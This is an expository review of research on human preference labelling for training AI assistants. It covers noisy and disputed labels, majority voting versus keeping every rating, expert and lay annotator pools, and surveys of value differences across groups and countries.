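This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that low-confidence labels were worth keeping. However, Gao and colleagues filtered labels using the same scores that defined the right answers, and no developer has such scores. They also had four pairs of answers for each of many thousands of prompts, so they probably still had enough data after discarding half. OpenAI had about 65,000 comparisons and could judge label quality only by its annotators' self-reported confidence.

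### Letting models correct the labels

A developer can also look for wrong labels in real data without a reference. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, each with the data in a different order. For each comparison, they subtracted the score of the answer the worker had rejected from the score of the one the worker had chosen, then averaged the result across the ten models. A negative average meant that the models gave the rejected answer a higher mean score, even though they had been trained on the worker's label.

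About 25% of the comparisons had a negative average, and others were close to zero. In one of those near zero, a user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers asked what kind of running or programme the user had in mind. At the other extreme, the average gap was above 9 when a user asked for a singer's home address and the worker had chosen a refusal over an answer that gave an address.

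The researchers then sorted the data by this average, divided it into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth:

| Part of the data | Result when trained on alone |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than guessing |
| Next 20% | About as good as guessing |
| Remaining 60% | Clearly better than guessing |

Sorting alone would produce much of this pattern, so the pattern does not show that a fifth of Anthropic's labels were harmful. If annotators split 73 to 27 between warm and blunt answers, as in the earlier example, the ten models would learn to favour warm ones, and all 27 blunt choices would rank near the bottom. A new model trained on those 27 alone would learn to favour blunt answers and fail on most test comparisons, even if all 27 annotators had reported their real preferences.

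Wang and colleagues checked the labels against GPT-4, an OpenAI model. On held-out data, GPT-4 agreed with the worker's choice for 95.6% of the 500 comparisons with the highest averages, but only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Many of those low-scoring labels were probably mistakes. But GPT-4 has its own preferences, and it could reject a sincere minority preference as the ten models did.

The researchers tried reversing the suspect labels, and they also tried softening them to keep the reward model from becoming overconfident. They sometimes combined these methods with a margin, which trained the reward model to produce larger score gaps where the ten models had produced larger ones.

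Wang and colleagues trained the assistant without the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. It drifted rapidly and erratically late in training when the labels were uncleaned, but the drift was steady with cleaned labels.

They then had GPT-4 compare the finished assistants' answers to about 100 helpfulness prompts and a similar number of hostile ones. The new methods clearly improved the answers to hostile prompts, but helped less with ordinary requests. One of the methods that improved answers to hostile prompts used only the margin and changed no labels, so correcting labels can't explain all of the improvement.

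It's also unclear whose preferences the cleaned models had learned. At least for much of training, they predicted the original workers' choices less well than reward models trained on the original labels. Wang and colleagues say the original-label models had fitted noise in the data, and they point to the cleaned models' steadier results on comparisons that GPT-4 had labelled. Another possibility is that cleaning moved the reward model away from the preferences of some of Anthropic's workers and toward GPT-4's.

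Reversing the minority's labels would be an improvement where they are factual mistakes, but on questions of taste it turns a split of 73 to 27 into a unanimous vote for warm answers. A developer who wanted to know what the public thinks would lose the minority's view, even without removing any annotators.

### When the split itself is the information

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree. They used two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five each. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers, unless all of them had at most a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

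The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

For example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Some people want a guide to buying jewellery and others want a quick opinion, and training won't make them agree unless the developer tells them which kind of answer to prefer.

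The researchers inferred these causes themselves and didn't always agree on them. When three of them classified the same pairs, their kappa was just under 0.6. Noise and disagreement are therefore hard to tell apart, even for people who have studied them closely.

Zhang and colleagues next trained reward models in two ways, using either the majority label for each pair or each annotator's label separately. The models trained on majority labels scored the two answers almost as far apart when annotators were divided as when they agreed. For one model, trained on HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, the average gap was 1.57 when annotators agreed, 1.22 when they were divided, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and some strongly preferred the other.

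Keeping every label made the models less confident on agreed pairs as well as divided ones. For MultiPref, the average probability a model assigned to the answer it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most annotators called a tie. The researchers concluded that neither method lets a standard reward model distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones.

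To solve this, they trained the model on every label and had it predict a range of scores for each answer, much like the method for detecting hidden context in Anthropic's data. This improved its ability to pick out pairs that divided annotators by 0.16, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The model therefore needs both the full set of labels and a way to represent the disagreement among them.

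The study also casts some doubt on experiments that use an AI model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues found that such judges consistently pick a winner even when people are divided, and that they can penalize an assistant for asking the user to clarify an unclear request. When GPT-4 prefers one assistant's answers, its choice may reflect one side of a disagreement over taste.

### Newer alternatives to deleting labels

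Two papers from 2026 support keeping awkward labels and changing how the model learns from them.

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) modified direct preference optimization so that people's sensitivity to differences between answers can vary. The standard method assumes that everyone is equally sensitive to a given difference in quality. Suppose the model scores one answer 3 points above another. With a sensitivity of 1, the predicted chance that people pick the higher-scoring answer is 95%, and a label that goes the other way brings a penalty of 3.0. If half of the choices instead have a sensitivity of 0.2 and half have 1.8, the predicted chance falls to 82% and the penalty to 1.7. The unexpected label then has less influence on the model, even though the average sensitivity is the same.

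The method uses the comparisons to learn how widely sensitivity varies. Imai and colleagues tested it on three datasets with two small open models. It improved the overall performance of one model, Pythia-2.8B, by 11.2 points, and the largest gains came where preferences seemed to vary most. They compared it with standard training, not with deleting weak labels, so the result shows that giving weak labels less influence can work, but not that it works better than deleting them.

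*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several approaches on simulated robots. Annotators judged pairs of movements, such as two attempts at walking. The filter set aside labels that the reward models rated as unreliable and reversed those that most strongly contradicted the models' predictions.

With labels from 100 annotators, a simple reward model produced an average score of 60.7 on walking and running tasks, and a similar model with the filter produced 67.3. With labels from ten annotators on tasks such as closing a drawer, the filter made almost no difference on average (62.5 with it, 62.7 without). Yuan and colleagues also write that filtering hurt performance on most tasks where the robots' movements were already near expert level, but the scores they report for those tasks are equal or higher with the filter.

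The filter was most useful when the researchers added random errors. For every extra 10% of labels they reversed, the filtered method lost about 2.5 points, while a more advanced model without a filter lost about 6.8. The unfiltered model started ten points ahead but had fallen behind once they had reversed an extra 30%. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that heavy noise does serious harm. They also found that filtering fails against random errors, but the two results are compatible because their filter removed close pairs, while this one targeted labels that contradicted the rest.

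Yuan and colleagues also increased the number of annotators from ten to 100 while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. The advanced single model got markedly worse, while a version with four specialized parts, which could learn different standards for judging a movement, performed about the same. The researchers attribute these results to people in the larger pool wanting different things, such as a stable walk or a fast one. More careless annotators could also have caused some of the decline. In either case, a larger crowd didn't help a model that had to fit everyone with a single score, at least for robots.

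### More comparisons or more labels for each

A developer with money for 30,000 labels could collect one label on each of 30,000 comparisons, or three on each of 10,000 and train on the majority label. For ordinary training data, collecting one label per comparison is usually better.

The flipped-label formula gives a rough way to compare the plans. If slips reverse a share e of labels, then in close calls each label is worth (1 − 2e)² of an error-free one. The following figures assume that annotators err independently, and that the reward model can average over similar comparisons:

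| Annotators' accuracy | Plan | Accuracy of training labels | Equivalent error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 30,000 comparisons, one label each | 82% | About 12,600 |
| 82% | 10,000 comparisons, majority of three | 92% | About 7,000 |
| 63% | 30,000 comparisons, one label each | 63% | About 2,000 |
| 63% | 10,000 comparisons, majority of three | 69% | About 1,500 |

On this measure, a majority vote of three labels is always worse than three single labels, because it is worth at most 2.25 single labels however inaccurate the annotators are. Labeling each situation once also covers three times as many situations with the same number of labels.

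OpenAI's results are consistent with this, although it didn't compare the two plans directly. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If that trend continued, tripling the comparisons would add about 1.7 points. If a majority vote of three labels is worth 1.7 single labels, as the calculation suggests, replacing each label with such a vote would add only about 0.8 points.

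Those are small gains for a lot of money. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, so a developer with plenty of labels might do better to spend any further money on computing.

Several labels per comparison are worth buying in four cases:

- To test models or annotators. If test labels are right only 82% of the time, a perfect reward model will appear to be 82% accurate. A careful annotator will also fail some questions through no fault of their own. A few hundred well-checked labels are a better test than thousands of doubtful ones.
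- To measure disagreement. With one label per comparison, nobody can see that people are divided about it. Three labels can miss it too: if people are evenly split, three annotators will all agree 25% of the time, and five about 6% of the time.
- To decide rare and important cases. A reward model can average over thousands of requests for a summary, but it may see only a handful about a particular drug interaction. If one of those labels is wrong, there may be no similar comparisons to correct it.
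- To make use of expensive material. If an expert spends an hour writing a difficult problem and another person can compare two solutions in ten minutes, a second and third opinion add little to the cost.

For the last case, the same calculation gives a rough threshold. If annotators are right 82% of the time, taking the majority of three labels is better value when preparing a comparison costs more than about twice as much as labelling it. If they are right 63% of the time, the threshold falls to about three quarters of the cost of a label. Model-written answers to existing prompts usually cost far less than that.

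In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend using repeated labels differently depending on the task. A majority vote suits tasks with an observable answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document. For tasks that draw on people's own experiences and beliefs, such as identifying sexist language, they recommend keeping the range of answers and warn against writing ever more detailed rules just to raise agreement. They describe a study of television violence whose researchers achieved high agreement that way but ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

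Many requests to an assistant fall between the two, so a developer may not know in advance which kind it has. Kraus and Kroll suggest starting with a small pilot and looking at why people disagreed. Xu and colleagues also recommend that developers publish each annotator's labels instead of only the combined result, as HelpSteer2 later did. This takes little extra work once the labels exist, and it lets other researchers check whether an apparent mistake came from an annotator with consistently different preferences.

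## Experiments that change who is in the pool

Filtering and repeating labels can only make better use of the judgements a pool supplies. Several researchers have instead kept the task fixed and changed the annotators. They found that models pick up differences between groups, though it is harder to tell which group's judgements are better.

### Training on one group's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, and about three people rated each answer. The researchers didn't test whether participants agreed with them,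 but they removed about a quarter of recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or answering in suspicious patterns.

The material was likely to divide people. All the prompts concerned gender, and many came from collections designed to expose bad behaviour. The model had no safety filtering, and the researchers told it to write some answers as a believer in patriarchy and others as an empathetic person. Groups might disagree less about answers to ordinary requests.

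Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. They also report that conservatives rated emotional awareness 27.9% higher than liberals did, and that Black participants rated it 44% higher than White participants did. Their detailed results, however, give 27.1% for conservatives on emotional awareness and 27.9% as the figure for sensitivity.

These percentages are differences in odds, so the differences in the share of people who agree are smaller. If half of women agree that an answer is toxic, their odds of agreeing are 1 to 1. Men's odds are 18% lower, at 0.82 to 1, so about 45% of men would agree. Similarly, if half of liberals call an answer emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would. If half of White participants do, about 59% of Black participants would.

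The researchers tested 14 characteristics against five qualities, which makes 70 tests. By chance alone, three or four should pass the usual 5% threshold. Seven did, all at about the 1% level or better, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them. The result for conservatives and emotional awareness is the weakest of the seven. Living in Germany rather than the United States made no clear difference to any of the five qualities.

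People in the same group also disagreed a lot. The researchers measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle several raters and graded scales. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A person's group is therefore a weak predictor of how they will rate a particular answer.

To see whether group differences carried over to models, Ali and colleagues trained one version of a model on women's toxicity ratings and another on the same number of men's. They used direct preference optimization, treating the higher-rated answer as the preferred one. They did the same with ratings of emotional awareness from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black participants. They repeated this with seven open models, and GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the results:

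| Groups compared | Difference in participants' ratings | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men had 18% lower odds of calling an answer toxic | Women's models scored 0.035 lower on toxicity |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives had 27% higher odds of calling an answer emotionally aware | Liberals' models scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness |
| White and Black participants | Black participants had 44% higher odds of calling an answer emotionally aware | White participants' models scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness |

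Toxicity scores ran from 0 to 1. Emotional awareness was a yes-or-no judgement, so a difference of 0.049 means about five more emotionally aware answers per hundred.

Whether those differences are large compared with the effect of training itself depends on the quality being rated. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the women's and men's models. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by only 0.083, and the gap between models trained on different groups was more than half that size.

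GPT-4o-mini decided what counted as emotionally aware, and its standard may be closer to that of liberal and White participants, so they may not be better teachers of emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues checked its scores against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, which doesn't rule this out. Asking Black and White participants which of the finished models' answers they preferred would have been a better check.

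A difference in how generously the groups rated probably doesn't explain the gaps either. If one group rated every answer slightly higher than another did, both would still rank the answers in the same order, and the training relies on that order. The groups must have ranked some answers differently or rated different answers. Each person rated only five answers drawn at random, so two groups didn't see exactly the same ones.

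The study is also limited by its sample of 138 Black participants, who could have supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. All seven models learned from the same people's ratings, so similar results across models don't show that another 138 people would have produced the same gap.

### Rating scales and ways of handling disagreement

Ali and colleagues also used the toxicity ratings to test how much detail a rating needs. Training on the original five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242. When they merged the ratings into three levels, the reduction was 0.225, and with two levels it was 0.198. The five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than the two-level one.

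Some of that advantage may come from having more data, because the two-level version left out every neutral rating. The researchers also converted five-point ratings instead of asking new participants to use the shorter scales. Even so, a developer who has already collected detailed ratings has little reason to simplify them.

They then compared five ways of handling disagreement between raters. The numbers of training labels below are estimates from the study's totals:

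| What the model learned from | Training labels | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | About 5,500 | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | About 1,800 | 0.229 |
| The most common rating for each answer | About 1,800 | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | About 1,800 | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | About 260 | 0.039 |

Averaging the ratings did about 45% better than majority voting, with both methods using one label per answer. The researchers emphasize that keeping every rating was 53% more effective than majority voting, and conclude that disagreement carries useful information. That comparison is less fair, because keeping every rating also gave the model about three times as many labels.

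Majority voting suits this task badly. If three people rate an answer 2, 3 and 4, no rating has a majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. The label is then one person's opinion, while averaging uses all three ratings. This may be why majority voting did hardly better than picking one person's rating.

The poor result for full consensus is probably due largely to the small amount of data, since raters gave identical ratings to only about 15% of answers. A developer who trained only on unanimous labels would face the same problem and would pay for many labels it never used.

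The training method also mattered. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimization lowered toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.020 for a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization. The difference between the methods is about four times the gap between the women's and men's models. A developer who recruits a balanced pool could still lose most of the benefit by choosing a poor training method.

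### Letting different groups choose a model

Developers can find out which existing model each group would choose without training a separate model for each group. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected the data for this from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They recruited participants through Prolific, with samples in the United Kingdom and the United States that roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they set quotas for each country so that places with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. All participants spoke English, and the group was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

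Participants had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models about anything they liked, about their values, or about something controversial. Up to four models replied to each opening message. Participants rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made a reply good, so participants had to use their own standards.

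In a survey beforehand, most participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided over whether a model's values should match their own, which scored 54 on average with a standard deviation of 26.

People from different backgrounds often asked about the same things. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people wrote nearly identical prompts asking whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people who asked the same question still gave different ratings, so differences in topic can't explain all of the disagreement.

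The ranking of models changed with the people sampled. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. The ranking also changed with the topic. An open model called Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but poorly in ordinary ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

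Some of these shifts may be due to chance. Even random samples of 100 participants differed considerably on which of the top ten models was best, and some regional groups may not have been much larger. A developer who tested two models on 100 people in one country could easily get a different winner if they repeated the test.

The researchers then asked what would happen if a small group chose one model for everyone. They repeatedly drew people from the British and American samples, found the model that each group rated highest on average, and measured how much the rest of the country liked it. In the American sample:

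- Larger representative groups were less likely to choose a model that the population disliked. Groups ranged from 10 to 100 people.
- Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by 100 representative people.
- Groups of 100 White people did slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but worse for people who weren't White.

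The result for White participants shows how an average can mislead. White people make up most of the American population, so sampling only White people measures the majority's taste more precisely. That can raise average satisfaction while making everyone else less satisfied, and a developer who tracked only the average would conclude that excluding minorities had improved the pool.

Representative sampling didn't produce a model that suited everyone either. Americans shown the most popular model alongside three others picked at random would choose it at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% if all four were equally good.

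PRISM tested choices between finished models, so it can't show what would happen if each group trained its own. Imai and colleagues came closer by training small models on comparisons from PRISM and the multilingual Community Alignment dataset. They measured how much more probable a model made the preferred answer than the rejected one. This margin tended to be lower than average for education groups with few participants. This was hard to see in the overall average, which weighted every comparison equally, because those groups supplied few comparisons. But they tested only 425 comparisons from each dataset, so the results for the smallest groups must be imprecise.

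### Experts and laypeople

A developer who hires experts usually hopes for more accurate labels rather than a different group's tastes. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared two pools of annotators on the same 209 items, each a prompt with two answers. One pool was made up of highly educated internal annotators who had gone through several rounds of training, and the other was hired from the general public. The items included general knowledge, mathematics, logic and tables. Annotators could choose either answer or call them equally good.

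The pools gave the same verdict on 70% of items and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, or about nine items. On the other quarter or so, one pool preferred an answer and the other called it a tie. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether one answer was noticeably better.

The researchers' colleagues then picked 85 items, deliberately favouring those on which the pools disagreed, and had GPT-4 judge them. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 64% of these items and with the outsiders on 44%.

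The two shares add up to 108%. If the pools give different verdicts on an item, GPT-4 can match only one of them, so the pools must have agreed on at least 8% of the 85 items. The true share was probably higher, because the pools disagreed on only about 63 of the original 209 items. If the 85 came from those 209, at least 22 were not disputes.

GPT-4's verdicts don't show that the experts were right. GPT-4 was trained partly on human feedback, and may favor the same answers as trained annotators. It may also avoid calling ties, as Zhang and colleagues found AI judges tend to do. If the outsiders called more ties than the experts did, that alone would make GPT-4 match the experts more often. The researchers could have checked both pools' judgments on mathematics and tables against the correct answers.

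*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) offers a stronger comparison because it also reports how well experts agreed with one another. Experts and crowdworkers judged replies in emotional conversations. In 48% of the conversations where the typical expert found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding, but no two experts disagreed in that way.

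In another set of conversations, crowdworkers saw a strong attempt to interpret the other person's feelings in 50% of cases, while experts saw one in 20%. Crowdworkers thought the reply "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" was a strong example of one of the skills in the study, but experts thought it was weak.

These results show that the experts applied a stricter and more consistent standard. A developer who wants an assistant to follow accepted methods of emotional support should probably use such experts. But the experts' agreement can also come from shared training, and the person receiving a reply may know best whether it felt dismissive. If ordinary people feel understood by a reply that experts dislike, the developer needs evidence about which kind of reply helps those people more.

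Crowdworkers have done poorly as judges of summaries too. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite studies from 2010 and 2021 in which crowdworkers' ratings didn't correlate with experts'. They also note that experts' ratings become reliable only after the experts meet to settle their differences. Some of the experts' advantage may therefore come from discussion, which a developer could also offer to laypeople. OpenAI did much the same when it trained its summary annotators.

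Hiring people with degrees doesn't necessarily make labels more consistent. In MultiPref, half of the labels for each comparison came from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field, yet Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.27. HelpSteer2 drew on about 1,000 American crowdworkers and had a kappa of 0.39. The datasets used different prompts and ways of rating, so HelpSteer2's workers weren't necessarily more careful.

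### The missing direct test

The most useful experiment would give a screened pool and a loosely selected pool the same prompts and budget, then train a model on each pool's labels. No published study appears to have done this, though some have come close.

MultiPref already contains much of the necessary data, because the other half of its labels came from ordinary crowdworkers. Researchers could train one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers'. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref to study a different question and picked one of the four labels at random for each comparison, which mixed the two groups. Comparing the two groups would also test the value of annotators having a degree, which differs from the value of their agreeing with the developer.

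*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides some evidence that a large number of labels can't replace careful selection. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set barely improved a reward model, while adding comparisons that had passed a selection process improved it steadily. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, did the human labelling over about nine months. Each comparison cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, so a small trained team need not be very expensive. But the unchecked comparisons didn't come from a loosely selected pool judging the same prompts, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the people and how much to the material.

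Gooding and Mansoor selected comparisons instead of people. From OpenAI's summarization data, they made four sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with the highest agreement between annotators, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement, and one chosen at random. They trained a reward model on each set. The set with a range of agreement produced the most accurate model on new comparisons, and the low-agreement set produced the least accurate.

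They also measured how closely each model's scores followed experts' rankings of other summaries. On this scale, 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order:

| Training set | Factual consistency | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.29 | −0.13 | 0.09 |

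The high-agreement comparisons helped the model most in judging whether a summary was accurate, and less in judging whether it was well organized and included the right things. Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one answer is obviously better, and that a model learns only superficial lessons from such comparisons. A developer who maximizes agreement could therefore get a model that recognizes clear errors but is worse at choosing between two decent answers. Screening people might have a different effect, because a screened pool can still judge difficult comparisons.

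Yuan and colleagues found in their robot experiments that enlarging the pool also hurt the method that filtered out unreliable labels. They think this is because the filter targeted individual bad labels rather than consistent differences in what people wanted. A developer of an AI assistant might face the same problem after recruiting a more varied crowd.

The earlier formula for flipped labels gives a rough prediction for the missing experiment. Suppose screened annotators are right 82% of the time and unscreened ones 69%, as estimated earlier for OpenAI's and Anthropic's annotators. In close calls, one screened label is then worth about 2.8 unscreened ones. With $30,000 to spend and screened labels at $3 each, the results would depend on the price of unscreened labels:

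| Pool | Price per label | Labels | Equivalent error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | $3.00 | 10,000 | About 4,100 |
| Loosely selected | $1.50 | 20,000 | About 2,900 |
| Loosely selected | $1.00 | 30,000 | About 4,300 |
| Loosely selected | $0.50 | 60,000 | About 8,700 |

The loosely selected pool would be the better value if its labels cost less than about 35% of the price of screened labels. But the formula covers only random mistakes, so shared errors or differences in taste between the pools could change the result.

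The choice of judges could therefore determine the result. The developer's own researchers would tend to favour the screened pool's model, because they hired those annotators for agreeing with them. A fairer test would check factual answers against reliable sources and have people from neither pool judge the rest, as OpenAI did when it used held-out annotators to evaluate InstructGPT. Those judges should include people like the assistant's users, and the researchers should report results for each group as well as the average.

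## Surveys of the public and audits of trained models

A developer who wants an assistant to suit the public needs to know how widely people's preferences vary and how much of that variation trained models reflect. Researchers at Meta measured both, and also found that a diverse pool of annotators helps little if the answers they choose between are all alike. Other researchers have audited trained models to see which groups' opinions they match.

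### Everyday requests in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. The researchers chose 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and a request for help changing a flat tyre. Each participant saw 20 of these prompts and picked their preferred answer to each from four short options.

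Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers. One was its ordinary reply. For the others, the researchers asked for answers reflecting different values, then selected one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced answer.

Most of the prompts used one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Traditional values stress religion, family ties, national pride and respect for authority, while secular-rational values put more weight on reason and individual choice. Survival values stress economic and physical security, while self-expression values stress tolerance, equality, the environment and having a say in decisions. In everyday answers, the differences can be mild:

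| Prompt | Answer at one end | Answer at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| What are some productivity hacks? | Traditional: keep a disciplined routine and learn from those who came before | Secular-rational: use findings from psychology, such as the way unfinished tasks stay on your mind |
| How do I create a budget? | Survival: cover the essentials and put at least 10% of your income into an emergency fund | Self-expression: work out what brings you joy and move money toward it |

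The researchers scored each person on each dimension, counting a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. In all five countries, the averages spread widely around the middle, and many people leaned each way on both dimensions.

Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts in their own words. They included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. GPT-4o classified which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced answer that people had seen, and its labels matched the researchers' 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions.

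### How much weight the 41% can bear

That figure leaves out every case in which someone picked Llama's ordinary reply, which was often the most popular answer. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Choosing at random would give 25%. On the budget question, the ordinary reply's recommended budget was 50% of income for necessities, 30% for other things and 20% for savings and debts. Many people may have wanted an answer like that, without encouragement to build a "financial fortress" or follow their passions.

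Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to leave these choices out. The ordinary reply usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, so counting it would have given those values two of the four options. When they did count it, scores shifted toward self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned toward survival.

Leaving out the ordinary reply also means that each person's score is based on very few choices. Americans saw about 14 prompts each on the two dimensions and picked the ordinary reply for most of them. That leaves five or six choices per person, or about three per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers would score at or above the middle on both dimensions about 40% of the time. If the lowest model scores were near the middle, random picks would give a result close to the reported 41%.

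People favoured the ordinary reply so strongly that they can't have been picking at random overall. But the 41% could reflect lasting differences in values, chance, or both. A better test would be whether people who choose a traditional answer to one prompt tend to choose traditional answers to others.

The comparison between countries has the same problem. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey, but the five countries' scores looked similar in this study. The researchers suspect this is because their prompts covered everyday tasks, while the World Values Survey's questions cover subjects such as God and abortion. Chance variation would also make countries look alike. If the researchers are right, recruiting annotators from more countries may add little variety of this kind on everyday requests, because most of the variation already exists within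 each country.

Leaving a value out isn't always a fault in a model. One prompt asked how mitochondria came to be part of human cells, and the traditional answer credited a "divine hand". Few developers would want a biology answer to change in that direction, no matter how many people prefer it.

### When the answers are all alike

The study's findings about the answers themselves are stronger. Annotators usually choose from two to four answers that a developer has drawn independently from one or more models. Some people who write about struggling with a loss would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If annotators see only secular answers, their choices can't reveal this difference in preference.

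The researchers checked whether each set of four answers to their survey prompts included at least one that leaned a given way. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% a survival answer. Making the models choose words more randomly didn't reliably help. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o's four answers all began with "Of course!" and nearly all asked what was on the user's mind.

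Asking a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without saying which values, helped much more. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%. GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinator now included a suggestion to spend just five minutes on the task and a remark that life isn't all about productivity. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

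They then tested whether models could learn different values from such sets. They took prompts from PRISM, the dataset in which 1,500 people rated models' replies, and had GPT-4o play an annotator who always preferred one kind of value. They compared three sources of answers and four training methods: showing the model ten examples in its prompt, training it to imitate the preferred answers, direct preference optimization, and a reinforcement learning method. GPT-4o also judged how often the trained model's answers expressed the chosen value more strongly than the original model's did, with 50% meaning no change. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B with direct preference optimization:

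| Preferred value | Ordinary answers from one model | Ordinary answers from 21 models | Varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Varied answers from one model taught the values much better than ordinary answers from 21 models. The three methods that change the model itself did better with varied answers in every test. Showing examples in the prompt usually worked better with varied answers too, but it failed for survival values, where the result was 43% for the smaller Llama model and 53% for the larger one.

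Using GPT-4o as the annotator kept the preferences consistent, which isolated the effect of the answers. It also made the task easier than learning from people, who don't pick the traditional answer every time and may care more about length or accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that a model can fail to learn even a perfectly consistent annotator's preference from ordinary answers, but not how well it would learn real people's values from varied answers.

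A model that has learned a value may also apply it where it doesn't help. When asked to compare organic and genetically modified food, the larger model trained for self-expression wrote mainly about corporate power, small farmers and gender equality. Zhang and colleagues used models like this only to measure what a model could learn from each set of answers, and don't recommend deploying them.

These results weaken the case for spending money on a diverse pool first. Changing one instruction costs almost nothing, while recruiting people in several countries is expensive and may achieve little if the answers don't differ in ways those people care about. The results also matter for screening, because if both answers express the same values, an applicant can agree with the developer about length or layout and still hold very different values.

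### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four answers. At the start of each conversation, three were deliberately varied and one was Llama's ordinary reply. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons.

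The researchers had at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts, so others can study how opinions differ on the same prompt. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, enough to start looking for consistent preferences in one person.

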